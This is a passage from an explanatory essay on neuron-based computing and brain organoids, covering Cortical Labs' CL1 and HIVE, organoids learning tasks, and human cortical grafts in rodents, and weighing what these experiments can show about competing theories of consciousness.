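The number of units may matter more for research. DishBrain's main results came from 20 cultures, whereas a facility in Melbourne runs 120 CL1s. With 120 units, experimenters could test more cultures for fewer sessions each, which would make their statistics more trustworthy.

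The company's demonstrations have become more elaborate. It has shown a CL1 running the video game Doom, and in October 2026 it presented a robot dog that neurons steer towards a target on a simple map. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, quotes Kagan saying that robots already walk and run impressively but struggle to decide where and when to act. The neurons therefore only choose the dog's direction, and Kagan calls the dog "a simple demonstration".

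The same month, Cortical Labs announced HIVE, which links 15 CL1s. Thompson (2026), in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, reports that the linked units divided tasks among themselves and became more accurate and efficient. As with the dog, a successful demonstration alone does not show how much the neurons contributed.

### FinalSpark's rented organoids

The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out organoids instead of flat cultures. Remote access costs $1,000 a month, and eight electrodes connect each organoid to a conventional computer, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*. Customers can stimulate the neurons, expose them to dopamine and serotonin as a training signal, and record their responses.

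There is no reason to think that these neurotransmitters make an organoid feel good, although the magazine calls them "feel-good" neurotransmitters. In a brain, small groups of neurons in and near the brainstem release them over wide areas, which changes how readily other neurons fire and how their connections adapt. FinalSpark's customers can therefore imitate one part of the brainstem's effect on the cortex without changing the wiring. The imitation is crude because the customer's program controls when the chemical arrives.

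### Reservoir computing

A program can learn to use neurons that learn nothing themselves. This is the idea behind reservoir computing, the technique in Brainoware, an organoid system that Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues described in *Nature Electronics* in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Software converts each input, such as a snippet of speech, into a pattern of electrical pulses.
2. The pulses make some neurons fire, and the activity spreads through the organoid. The response depends on how the pulses combine and, for a short time, on earlier pulses.
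3. Electrodes record the response as a list of numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ.
4. The software multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so that score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.
5. On practice examples with known answers, the software adjusts the weights until the scores are as close as possible to the right answers.

Training changes only the weights in the last step. The organoid serves as the reservoir, so it has to respond differently to different inputs but does not have to change.

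For example, suppose we want to detect whether exactly one of two pulses, A and B, has arrived. We can't do this by checking whether a weighted sum of the pulses passes a threshold, because if either pulse alone pushes the sum over the threshold, both together push it further over. But suppose the organoid has one neuron that fires after either pulse and another that fires only after both.

| Pulse A | Pulse B | Neuron 1 (either pulse) | Neuron 2 (both pulses) | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
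|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off | On | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On | On | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both weights start at zero, the score is always zero, which is right in two cases out of four. With weights of 1 and −1, the score is right in all four. Training has raised accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent without changing the two neurons. The neurons contribute by combining the pulses in a way that a weighted sum cannot, but they could do that before training started.

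Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues note in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* that Brainoware classified speech snippets and predicted the behaviour of equations. Cai's team also reported that the organoid's own network changed, which they regarded as a form of unsupervised learning (learning without being told the right answers). They may well be right, but higher accuracy is not enough to show it, because adjusting the weights would raise accuracy anyway.

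Some recent headlines say that organoids can "read" Braille, which could lead readers to make the same mistake. In *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (2025), researchers converted touch signals from Braille characters into stimulation and used software to identify the characters from the organoids' responses. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reports that accuracy reached 83 per cent when they combined organoids. The experiment had no closed loop, and the researchers describe it as a study of encoding and decoding, not a direct test of organoid learning.

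Three organoids did better than one, and *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026) reports that the scientists are not sure why. The reason may be statistical. If each organoid let the software answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote of three would be right 78 per cent of the time, even if the organoids had no connection to one another. The researchers propose checking whether the organoids' errors are correlated.

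### When the tissue has to change

A frozen readout is the control that separates these possibilities. Researchers choose the rule that turns firing into answers before training starts and don't change it afterward. If performance still improves, something other than the readout must have changed.

That change need not be learning, because neurons' responses can also drift or weaken for other reasons. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026), for instance, repeated stimulation made the organoids respond less. As with DishBrain, researchers therefore also need to test cultures that receive the same pulses regardless of how they perform, and a chip with no cells. The chip without cells matters because apparent learning may not require neurons. Robbins and colleagues mention a study in which an inanimate hydrogel, a water-filled polymer, appeared to learn Pong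 when researchers connected it to the game.

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), a team from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, used several of these controls in *Embodied Neurocomputation*. They had flat cultures on CL1s steer a simulated agent to food on a six-by-six grid. The neurons received one signal if the smell of food was strongest ahead, another if to the left, and a third if to the right or behind. The software then counted spikes in three regions of the chip and moved the agent forward, turned it left or turned it right, depending on which region was most active relative to its resting level. The neurons received regular bursts of stimulation after a rewarded move and random pulses after any other move, much as in DishBrain.

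The team varied how it coded the signals, including the frequency, strength and width of the pulses and the pace of the game. It tried 1,296 combinations on 16 cultures, retested 64 of them on ten other cultures, and found 12 that consistently beat the baselines. Over five short episodes with rests in between, the best settings scored 5.6 times as high as a recording of spontaneous activity and 1.25 times as high as a deep Q-network, a standard learning algorithm, given the same number of moves.

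The rules for coding, readout and feedback stayed fixed during each trial, except that the software remeasured the resting level before each episode. With the best settings, the agent's moves matched the smell more closely from one episode to the next. There was no such improvement when the chip held fluid without neurons, or when the team shuffled which region controlled which move. This is good evidence that the neurons changed in a way that suited the task.

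The analysis of matching is limited to the best and worst 1 per cent of settings, and the match declined with the worst. The team also cannot rule out effects left over from earlier trials, because the rest between trials was no longer than the rest between episodes.

### Organoids that balance a pole

Robbins and colleagues gave mouse cortical organoids the harder problem of keeping a simulated pole upright on a moving cart. The task is like balancing a ruler on an open palm, and a brief lapse is enough to fail.

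The researchers first stimulated individual neurons and recorded which others responded. They then picked two neurons to receive pulses at a rate that encoded the pole's angle, and two whose firing pushed the cart. Each attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. If the last five attempts were worse on average than the last 20, they gave other neurons in the organoid a short burst of stimulation before the next attempt. The organoid received no training signal while balancing the pole.

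The experiment compared three training conditions in 15-minute cycles: no training signal, pulses to five neurons in random order, and "adaptive" pulses to a pair of neurons. A reinforcement learning algorithm chose the pair, favouring pairs that had previously led to improvement. A cycle counted as proficient if its best tenth of attempts lasted at least 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1 per cent of results from a random controller.

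| Training signal | Cycles | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with the others | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), which announced the published version, compares a success rate of 4.5 per cent for random training with 46 per cent for adaptive training. These figures appear to come from different kinds of experiment, since the 46 per cent matches the experiments that used adaptive training in every cycle. In experiments that alternated the methods, the rates were 4.4 and 22.8 per cent, a smaller but still large difference.

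Both the software and the tissue changed in this experiment. The algorithm learned which pulses to send but did not control the cart. Signals had to pass through the organoid from the same input neurons to the same output neurons, so longer balancing reflects a change in the tissue. This is the main difference from a reservoir computer, where software could produce the whole improvement.

The random pulses are an imperfect control because they went to five neurons instead of two. They may also affect the network themselves, since *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes earlier work in which random background stimulation stabilised connections after training. Replaying one organoid's adaptive pulses to another would be a closer control.

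The improvement also disappeared after a 45-minute rest. David Haussler, one of the researchers, suspects that lasting improvement will require organoids with several of the brain regions that animals use to learn.

Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who did not take part, concluded that the capacity for adaptive computation is "intrinsic to cortical tissue itself". He points out that the organoids had no dopamine, body or sensory experience. But the algorithm selected which changes to encourage, as reward circuits do in an animal. Without any training signal, organoids were proficient in about one cycle in 44. The experiment shows that cortical tissue can adapt to a task, but not that it can do so without a training signal.

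### What researchers can set by hand

These experiments give a fair idea of which parts of a living system's architecture researchers can now choose.

| Feature | Can researchers set it? | How, or what prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Yes | Software decides what follows each action |
| Input coding | Yes | Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 versions |
| Input and output neurons | Yes | Robbins and colleagues picked them individually |
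| Mix of cells | Mostly | Flat cultures can combine cortical, hippocampal and supporting cells |
| Patterned growth | Partly | Researchers can shape the tissue, but not each connection |
| Links between cultures | Partly | Software links are easy to adjust, but living fibres are not |
| Layered cortex | No | Rough layers can form, but nobody can specify their wiring |
| Long-range loops | No | The tissue is too small, and its fibres are hard to direct |
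| Workspace | No | It needs specialised systems that the tissue lacks |

The features researchers control best are mostly outside the tissue, such as feedback and input coding. Researchers can change these in a moment and change them back, but the tissue's growth takes weeks and is hard to reverse.

Researchers are getting better at growing organoids with distinct regions. The Transmitter's *Polarized cortical organoids mimic brain’s regional layout* (2026) describes cortical organoids whose gene activity varies from front to back as it does in a second-trimester fetal brain. This gives parts of the organoid different regional identities, but it does not make them do different jobs or exchange signals as mature regions would.

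Links between cultures can be living or electronic. Starr (2026), in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*, reports that three connected organoids learned something the others could not. Electronic links like HIVE's are easier to switch on, delay or reverse, so they are better for controlled experiments. But proponents of IIT would not treat a connection through a digital computer as equivalent to one made of synapses.

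HIVE looks a little like a workspace because a network connects its separate groups of neurons, but it divides a task among the cultures instead of broadcasting one piece of information to all of them. Programmers could presumably send one culture's output to the other 14, but then the computer would be doing the broadcasting, and supporters of GNWT would have to decide whether that counts.

Layers and long-range loops are harder because nobody can yet program living fibres to connect particular cells. Assembloids form connections between thalamic and cortical tissue, but researchers choose only which tissues to join. They also have limited access to the tissue that grows. The electrode array in the pole experiment touched only one side of the organoid and could stimulate through at most 32 electrodes at once. *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*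 lists better arrays for three-dimensional tissue as one aim of future work.

Researchers who cannot build a circuit can sometimes find one already in the tissue. In the pole experiment, organoids did better when stimulating one neuron reliably made another fire within 18 milliseconds. This measure accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the best performance across 30 experiments. Researchers can find a path between two neurons this way, but they are unlikely to find a global workspace.

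## Human cortical tissue transplanted into rats and mice

A live animal can supply much of what neurons on a chip lack, including blood vessels, senses, muscles and a working brainstem. Pașca's group at Stanford University has transplanted human cortical organoids into rodents in two main experiments. In 2022 it reported grafts in rats whose brains were otherwise intact. In 2026 it reported grafts in mice that had never developed most of their cortex, so nearly all their cortical tissue was human.

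The mice are more useful for comparing theories of consciousness, because the theories differ on whether an animal without a cortex feels anything. The rats provide better evidence that human neurons can exchange signals with an animal's own neurons.

### Grafts in newborn rats

Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, injected organoids into the touch area of the cortex in rats that were three to seven days old. At that age, fibres from the thalamus were still growing into the area. The rats had no working thymus, so their immune systems did not reject the human cells.

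Scans about two months later showed a graft in 81 per cent of the animals. In rats that the team scanned repeatedly, the grafts grew ninefold in volume over three months. Rat blood vessels and microglia grew into the human tissue.

The neurons also matured further than they do in a dish. At seven to eight months, their cell bodies were 1.5 times as wide as those in organoids of the same age, and the branches that receive signals were six times as long in total. Their gene activity was closest to that of the late fetal period, so they were still immature. The grafts contained neuron types found in different layers of the cortex, but these did not form layers, and the grafts had no inhibitory human neurons.

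This growth, like cell stress in organoids, makes it harder to vary only the architecture, because moving an organoid into a rat changes the size, shape and electrical properties of its neurons as well as their connections.

The rats tolerated the tissue well. About three quarters were alive a year after the operation, and the team found no problems with movement or memory. The neurobiologist Giorgia Quadrato told The New York Times (2022) that the human tissue had not made the rats more human, and they scored no better than other rats on learning tests. *Author Correction* (Revah, Gore and colleagues, 2026) amended the paper on 3 August, so exact figures are best taken from the corrected version.

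### Whiskers and light

Revah and colleagues used a modified rabies virus that spreads backwards across synapses to find out which rat neurons send signals to the graft. The virus spread from the human neurons to neurons in the rat's thalamus and in the cortex around the graft. In brain slices, stimulating the rat's fibres made human neurons respond quickly, and a drug that blocks glutamate receptors stopped the response.

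The team then tested whether a sensation could reach the graft in a living animal. They had engineered the human neurons to fire in response to blue light, so they could identify them with a flash. When they moved the whiskers of anaesthetised rats, 54 per cent of the neurons identified this way (13 neurons in three rats) fired more.

The response peaked after about 650 milliseconds. A rat's own touch cortex usually starts responding within about 10 milliseconds, so the signal may have taken an indirect route. It may also have set off one of the graft's spontaneous bursts, which lasted about 460 milliseconds and came about two seconds apart. The finding shows that touch can influence the human neurons, but not that they process it as a rat's own cortex would. Because the rats were under anaesthesia, the graft's response is not evidence that they felt anything.

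To test signals from the graft to the rat's brain, the researchers put an optical fibre into the graft. They gave thirsty rats five-second periods of blue or red light in random order. Licking a spout produced water during blue light but nothing during red light. On the first day the rats licked equally under both colours. By day 15, eight of the nine rats with light-sensitive grafts licked more under blue light.

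None of the nine control rats learned this. Their grafts contained a fluorescent protein but not the light-sensitive channel, so the same light did not make the human neurons fire. The trained rats had therefore learned from the graft's activity, not from seeing the light. Stimulating the graft also activated regions of the rat brain involved in motivation, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the periaqueductal grey.

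Revah and colleagues say that the human neurons can "drive reward-seeking behaviour". The activity of these neurons served as a cue that licking would be rewarded with water, but it didn't make the rats want water. The result is still strong evidence that activity starting in human neurons can change what an animal does.

The experiment is not much help in testing theories of consciousness, because the rats kept nearly all of their own brains. If a rat felt something when the light came on, its own cortex or brainstem could have produced the feeling. Any theory on which ordinary rats can be conscious implies that these rats can be too, for the same reasons.

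### Vision and a forebrain of rat cells

Other groups have shown that grafts can respond to visual input as well as touch. A team led by Duygu Kuzum at the University of California, San Diego, implanted human cortical organoids in mice and monitored them for several months through transparent graphene electrodes. The National Eye Institute reports that the organoids reacted to visual stimuli in the same way as the surrounding tissue.

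In 2023 another team put human forebrain organoids into adult rats with injuries to the visual system. According to *From Brain Organoids to Translational Neurology*, these grafts also formed working connections and responded to what the rats saw. So the host does not have to be a newborn, though an injured adult brain may accept new connections more readily than usual.

In 2024 Jun Wu and colleagues replaced a much larger part of the mouse brain with cells from a closely related species, the rat. They disabled the gene *Hesx1* in mouse embryos, which kept the forebrain from forming, and added rat stem cells at a very early stage. In the resulting chimeras, the rat cells formed the missing forebrain tissue, which still worked in adulthood.

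The rat tissue developed at the pace of the mouse, but Pașca told NPR (*Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease*, 2026) that human brain cells develop at least 20 times more slowly than those of mice and keep their own timing even inside a mouse. This slow development was the main obstacle to larger human grafts, because by the time human neurons had grown fibres a few millimetres long, the mouse's neurons had already made most of the available connections.

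### A mouse without most of its cortex

In a paper from Pașca's group that *Nature* published on 16 September 2026, Kaganovsky and colleagues prevented the mouse's own cortical tissue from competing with the transplant. Cottier reports in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds* that they deleted from mouse embryos a gene that controls the formation of the cerebral cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They called the animals apallial mice, after the pallium, the part of the embryonic forebrain that produces both structures.

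Farahany and Seth (2026) report in *Xenocortical mice* that the mice were missing about 98 per cent of the cortex and hippocampus. Total brain volume fell by about half. The deeper structures remained, including the brainstem, and the mice moved about so well that nobody watching them could tell what they lacked, Pașca told NPR. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, who was not involved, thought the mice had found other ways to do things with the parts of the brain they still had.

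Some apallial mice grew up without grafts. Others, called xenocortical mice, received four human cortical organoids within days of birth, each with about 100,000 neurons. A few months later, the four grafts together contained about four million neurons, ten times the number transplanted.

In seven mice that the team measured after three months, human tissue made up 91.9 per cent of all cortical tissue by volume. This figure does not measure how much of the empty space the graft filled. Even a modest graft would have made up a high percentage, because so little mouse cortex remained.

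For example, suppose a normal cortex has a volume of 100 units and an apallial mouse keeps 2. A graft of 23 units would make up 92 per cent of the resulting 25 units of tissue, while leaving three quarters of the space empty. The real grafts were probably larger, since Pașca says they took up most of the space. But they supplied about four million human neurons, far fewer than the roughly 14 million mouse neurons that the genetic change removed.

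### What grew in the space

The human cells developed into several types of cortical cell, including neurons of the fifth layer that send long fibres to distant parts of the nervous system. The researchers found that some of these neurons resembled von Economo neurons, which are large, spindle-shaped cells found in humans, other great apes, elephants and whales, but not in rodents. Scientists have linked von Economo neurons to social and emotional processing.

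The cells did not appear in the earlier rat experiment (Starr, 2026, *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened*). Pașca does not know why they appeared this time. He suggests that neurons may need access to distant targets, or chemical factors that a dish does not provide.

The cells resemble von Economo neurons in shape and genes, but this does not show that they function in a mouse as von Economo neurons do in a person. In people, those neurons sit in particular regions of a mature cortex. The graft had no such regions, and after about six months its tissue was comparable to a human cortex around the middle of gestation. Pașca told NPR that the transplanted cells "don't know where up and down really is", so they do not form layers.

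Fibres from the graft reached the thalamus, other structures below the cortex and the spinal cord. Mouse neurons also grew connections into the graft, and some inhibitory mouse neurons settled there. Human inhibitory neurons were largely absent because the researchers had deliberately left out the organoids that would have provided them.

Recordings showed waves of activity that crossed the whole graft in about a tenth of a second, and bursts like those in fetal tissue. Farahany and Seth compare the graft to an orchestra tuning up before it plays a symphony. The waves show that human neurons in different parts of the graft were communicating, but the activity was more synchronised and less varied than is typical of the cortex in a waking mouse.

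### Behaviour in the three groups

Kaganovsky and colleagues compared xenocortical mice with apallial mice and with control mice that had a normal cortex. If the graft had no effect on behaviour, xenocortical mice should behave like apallial mice, and the last column of this table should show no differences.

| Test | Xenocortical mice compared with controls | Xenocortical mice compared with apallial mice |
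|---|---|---|
| Memory in a Y-shaped maze | Both above chance | Only xenocortical mice above chance |
| Trace conditioning | Worse | Same deficit |
| Spontaneous behaviour | Different | Different, and closer to controls |
| Time at the centre of a dark chamber | Less | Less |
| Rearing on the hind legs | Less | Not less |
| Withdrawal from heat and touch | Similar | Similar |
| Gait after a shortage of oxygen | Worse | Worse |

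The Y-shaped maze tests working memory. Mice tend to prefer places they have not just explored, so a mouse that remembers where it has been should favour the less familiar arm. Controls and xenocortical mice did better than chance, but apallial mice did not. Pașca told NPR that the xenocortical mice were also better than apallial mice at interacting with others, and that the human cells were "perhaps contributing to restoring some of these lost functions".

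"Perhaps" is warranted, because one group can beat chance while another fails to, even if the two hardly differ. Suppose xenocortical mice chose the unfamiliar arm 60 per cent of the time and apallial mice 57 per cent, each with a margin of error of 8 points. Only the xenocortical mice would be clearly above 50 per cent, but the 3-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. Showing that the graft improved memory requires comparing the two groups directly.

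Even a clear improvement would not prove that the mouse was using the human neurons to remember, because a graft also changes the shape of the brain and may release substances that help nearby mouse neurons grow. A stricter test would be to switch off the human neurons briefly and see whether the same animal's memory gets worse. Researchers activated a graft with light in the rat experiment, and similar methods can silence neurons. Move the Needle's *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026) notes that the team has not established which actions require the transplanted cells.

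Trace conditioning requires a mouse to connect two events separated in time, such as a tone and an unpleasant puff of air a moment later. Xenocortical and apallial mice both did poorly at it. In ordinary animals, this kind of learning usually depends on the hippocampus. Both groups largely lacked one, and a cortical graft would not be expected to replace it.

Lavazza (2026) reports in *When sentience becomes a moving target* that the grafted mice fell between the other two groups in spontaneous behaviour, and that their movement was broadly normal, with some differences in coordination.

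Possible signs of anxiety are the main exception to this partial recovery. Xenocortical mice spent less time at the centre of a dark chamber than either of the other groups, and they stood on their hind legs less than controls. Researchers usually interpret both behaviours as signs of anxiety, so Lavazza and Farahany and Seth think the mice's welfare needs closer monitoring.

But imperfect coordination, rather than anxiety, might make a mouse keep to the walls or avoid standing up. Rearing is also weak evidence about the graft, since xenocortical mice did not rear less than apallial mice. Time at the centre is more informative, because the graft seems to have moved the mice further from normal on that measure.

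Heat and touch produced similar withdrawal responses in all three groups. This rules out a large change in basic reflexes, but not a change in how pain feels. The spinal cord can produce withdrawal even when injury has separated it from the brain, so a mouse could pull its paw away normally even if it felt more pain than a control mouse, less pain, or none.

### Whether the graft works as part of the brain

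Scientists not involved in the mouse study disagree about how far the human tissue had integrated into the mouse's brain. Simon Schäfer, an organoid researcher at the Technical University of Munich, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the integration is "well documented at the cellular and anatomical levels, but not functionally". He accepts that fibres run in both directions. He says the graft needs such connections to work as part of the brain, but they do not prove that it does, especially while its activity still resembles that of developing tissue.

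Pașca describes the connections as functional, and Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) summarises the paper as showing "working connections". Cottier is more cautious, reporting that it is unclear how much the human and mouse neurons interacted. Schäfer's standard seems the right one for testing theories of consciousness, because most of them concern what signals do, not just whether a path exists for them. By that standard, the evidence is better for the earlier, smaller grafts.

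| | Grafts in rats (2022) | Grafts in mice (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Host's own cortex | Intact apart from the graft site | About 98 per cent missing |
| Maturity of the graft | Late fetal, at seven to eight months | Mid-gestation, at about six months |
| Layers | None | None |
| Signals from host to graft | Human neurons responded to fibre stimulation and whisker movement | Mouse neurons grew connections into the graft |
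| Signals from graft to host | Rats learned to lick when human neurons fired | Fibres reached the spinal cord |

The oxygen experiment offers some indirect evidence that the human tissue functions in the mice. Newborn mice normally tolerate low oxygen well, but it easily damages the developing human brain. When the team deprived the animals of oxygen, the human tissue was injured, and only the xenocortical mice developed gait problems.

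Apallial mice walk well without a graft, so losing the graft's contribution should not by itself be enough to disturb their gait. The disturbance therefore doesn't establish that these mice relied on the human neurons to walk. They may have come to depend on the graft as they grew up, or the injured tissue may have sent abnormal signals to the rest of the brain. Swelling or inflammation might also have harmed healthy mouse tissue nearby. Only the first two possibilities would count as functional integration.

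In the same collection of comments, Moritz Helmstaedter, who maps neural circuits at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, calls the mice a "highly artificial construct". He thinks nobody can yet say whether the tissue reproduces properties of the human brain or only resembles it by superficial criteria, because so much about how neurons, supporting cells and the immune system interact is still unknown. He rates the significance for basic research as moderate.

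Others also separate the technique from what it can teach. The summary at the top of *Mäuse mit Großhirn aus menschlichen Stammzellen* (Knoblich, Helmstaedter and Schäfer, 2026) calls the technical progress important but the benefit for brain research unclear so far. Alysson Muotri, a geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Cottier that the work is a technical tour de force. But he thinks it is hard to separate the activity of human neurons from that of mouse neurons, and he would rather rely on fully human systems. Simon Hippenmeyer, a neuroscientist in Austria, was more enthusiastic and called the result "absolutely transformative".

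Helmstaedter's doubt matters more for medicine than for theories of consciousness. A researcher studying autism needs the tissue to behave like a human cortex, but none of the leading theories requires neurons to be human. The animal's organisation matters more for those theories, so the lack of layers and specialised areas is a bigger limitation than any doubt about how human the cells are.

### What the theories expect

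Most current theories of consciousness give the cortex a central role in mammals. If control mice are conscious, supporters of these theories should expect apallial mice to have little or no experience. But a little cortex remains, and someone who holds Zeki's view that small areas can produce their own experiences might think it is enough.

The cortex-centred prediction for xenocortical mice depends on whether the graft functions like a cortex. Farahany and Seth say that being such a mouse may well feel like nothing at this stage, because the waves in the graft look so unlike the activity of a waking cortex. They expect consciousness to become more plausible if the tissue forms layers, distinct areas and circuits with inhibitory neurons.

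Brainstem-centred theorists, by contrast, think all three groups could have basic experiences because all three have a brainstem, even if the apallial mice's experiences were much poorer. The graft could change what a mouse experiences without being the reason it has experiences at all.

Global neuronal workspace theory usually centres on the cortex in practice, but it has more specific requirements. Its supporters would expect apallial mice to have lost most of the cortical workspace, and filling the gap with neurons would not be enough to restore it.

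The graft has neurons with long fibres, and waves can cross all of it. But as with the bursts in an organoid, there is no evidence that these waves broadcast particular information. Supporters of the theory would therefore probably expect xenocortical mice to lack a cortical workspace for now. They could also argue that surviving structures below the cortex have become the workspace, since the theory defines a workspace by its function.

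| Type of theory | Control mice | Apallial mice | Xenocortical mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-centred | Conscious | Little or no experience | Depends on how the graft works, and probably not yet |
| Brainstem-centred | Conscious | Conscious, perhaps with poorer experience | Conscious, perhaps with altered experience |
| Workspace | Conscious, if mice have a workspace | Not conscious, unless other structures provide a workspace | Not conscious, unless the graft or other structures provide a workspace |

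The sharpest disagreement is about apallial mice, which contain no human tissue. A good measure of consciousness in those mice would be more useful than further grafts for deciding whether consciousness depends on the cortex or the brainstem. The xenocortical mice could help show whether restoring cortical tissue restores consciousness and, if so, how organised the tissue has to be.

### Why the behaviour does not decide between them

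To use the mice's measured behaviour to test the theories' predictions about which mice have experiences, researchers need a behaviour that only a conscious mouse could produce. They also need to show that only a conscious mouse could produce it without assuming that one of the theories is true.

Supporters of different theories of consciousness can accept the maze result without changing their views. Someone who thinks the cortex is necessary for consciousness can say that the graft has begun to restore consciousness along with memory. A brainstem-centred theorist can say that apallial mice are conscious but forgetful, and that the graft has improved their memory. A workspace theorist might regard holding a location in mind as a function of the workspace, but a mouse might solve a simple maze in some other way.

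Walking, exploring and pulling away from heat are also compatible with all the theories. Apallial mice do these things, and a brainstem-centred theorist may see them as conscious for that reason, but a cortex-centred theorist can reply that deep structures can control all of this behaviour unconsciously. The shared deficit in trace conditioning may not favour cortex-centred theories, even though scientists have associated this kind of learning with consciousness in animals. Farahany and Seth note that the test may simply track the missing native tissue, and a mouse without a hippocampus could feel the puff of air but fail to connect it with the tone.

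The signs of anxiety are no more decisive. An anxious-looking mouse could consciously feel anxiety that comes from the brainstem, the graft or both, or it could be in a defensive state that it does not feel. In that case, the graft would have changed its behaviour without changing its experience.

Farahany and Seth suggest a battery of tests. One candidate uses patterns of sounds. Suppose a mouse repeatedly hears four identical tones followed by a different one, and then hears five identical tones. The last tone matches the one before it but breaks the longer pattern. A brain that responds to the break must have kept track of the whole pattern, which is more demanding than noticing a new sound. Another candidate is a test for unlimited associative learning, an open-ended ability to learn about new and complex combinations of events.

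They propose that the more closely xenocortical mice match ordinary mice on such tests, the stronger the evidence that the xenocortical mice have at least mouse-like experience. This is reasonable when the mice perform well but less so when they perform badly, because the tests demand memory and complex learning, and a brainstem-centred theorist does not think an animal needs either to feel something. Everyone could accept that a low-scoring mouse could not do the task and still disagree about whether it was conscious.

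Measuring brain activity would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could compare the perturbational complexity index in the three groups, both awake and under anaesthesia, as they have done in ordinary rats. But an apallial mouse might get a low score just because it has hardly any cortex to record from, and treating that score as a sign of unconsciousness would assume that consciousness requires a cortex.

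The mice were also too immature for the most interesting comparison. The experiments ended 177 days after the human stem cells began forming organoids. NPR reports that the team chose to stop before the tissue could form a connection that some developmental researchers consider a hallmark of consciousness. Farahany, who served unpaid on the study's external ethics board, supports that choice.

Farahany and Seth write that the mice already had substantial connections between the thalamus and the graft at three to four months of age, but still lacked cells that such networks need to work on a large scale. Growing the grafts for longer, or adding organoids that supply inhibitory neurons, might produce the organised activity that cortex-centred theorists are looking for. Researchers could then test whether that activity changes the mice's behaviour, but a brainstem-centred theorist would still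 think the apallial mice had been conscious all along.

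## What the systems can and cannot test when compared

An experiment with living neurons can help decide between theories of consciousness only if it changes one feature of the system without changing much else, and the theories disagree about how that change affects experience. Most experiments so far meet one of these conditions better than the other.

| Comparison | What researchers varied | What else changed | What they measured | Where theories disagree |
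|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical organoids and flat cultures | Three-dimensional arrangement | Cell types, maturity and oxygen supply | Timing and order of firing | IIT and local theories allow some experience in both, but global and brainstem-centred theories expect none in either |
| Slices of cortex and regrown cultures, both given arousal chemicals | Whether the original circuits survive | Damage to cells and the mix that remains | Complexity of activity | IIT allows for more experience in the slice, but GNWT expects none in either |
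| Pain-pathway assembloid with and without NaV1.7 | One type of channel | How easily some neurons fire | Coordination between the four parts | The change might matter under IIT, but not under body-based accounts |
| DishBrain with three kinds of feedback | What follows a hit or a miss | Amount, strength and timing of stimulation | Hits and firing patterns | Feedback matters more if consciousness depends on sensing and acting than it does under GNWT |
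| Organoids balancing a pole | Training signal | Number of neurons stimulated | Balancing time | No clear disagreement, since most theories allow learning without experience |
| Rats with light-sensitive or ordinary human grafts | Whether light makes the human neurons fire | Very little | Licking | No disagreement, since the rat's own brain could produce any experience |
| Control, apallial and xenocortical mice | Amount and origin of cortical tissue | Hippocampus, brain shape and maturity of cells | Behaviour, and waves in the graft | Cortex-centred and brainstem-centred theories disagree about apallial mice |

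The rat experiment has the cleanest controls, because its two groups differed mainly in one protein, but the theories don't imply different conclusions about those rats. They do imply different conclusions about the mice, whose groups differ in much more than the presence of a cortex. A more useful experiment would use the rat experiment's on-off control in the mice.

### Whether the substrate stays the same

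In practice, researchers have trouble changing the architecture and substrate of these systems independently, though the case for using them is that the substrate stays fixed while the architecture varies. *Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models of intrinsic cortical network assembly* (Hernandez, 2026) notes that spontaneous activity in human organoids becomes stronger and more structured as they mature. An older organoid therefore differs from a younger one in its cells as well as its circuits.

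Changing an organoid's circuits can also change its cells, as Revah and colleagues found when they transplanted organoids into rats. Kelley, Revah and colleagues attribute the immaturity of organoids in a dish partly to a lack of sensory input (*Host circuit engagement of human cortical organoids transplanted in rodents*). A researcher who fuses thalamic and cortical tissue into an assembloid to study the loop between them might therefore also end up with more mature neurons. If the assembloid then behaved differently, the cause could be either the loop or the neurons' maturity.

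Missing cells and blood vessels cause a similar problem, because a system's substrate includes its supporting cells. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* describes transplanting organoids into mice as one way to give them a blood supply, but this adds immune cells and new connections at the same time as vessels.

Electrodes can also change the material. A pulse makes neurons fire regardless of their usual inputs, and repeated pulses can strengthen or weaken synapses. Cultures that start out alike may therefore differ physically after an hour of different feedback. Researchers who study learning want this change, but it means the feedback is no longer the only difference between the cultures.

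How much an organoid's biological shortcomings matter depends on the theory. For a functionalist, immature cells are a problem only if they function differently from mature ones. On Seth's view, metabolism may help explain consciousness, so an organoid with an oxygen-starved core could lack something important even if its wiring were perfect.

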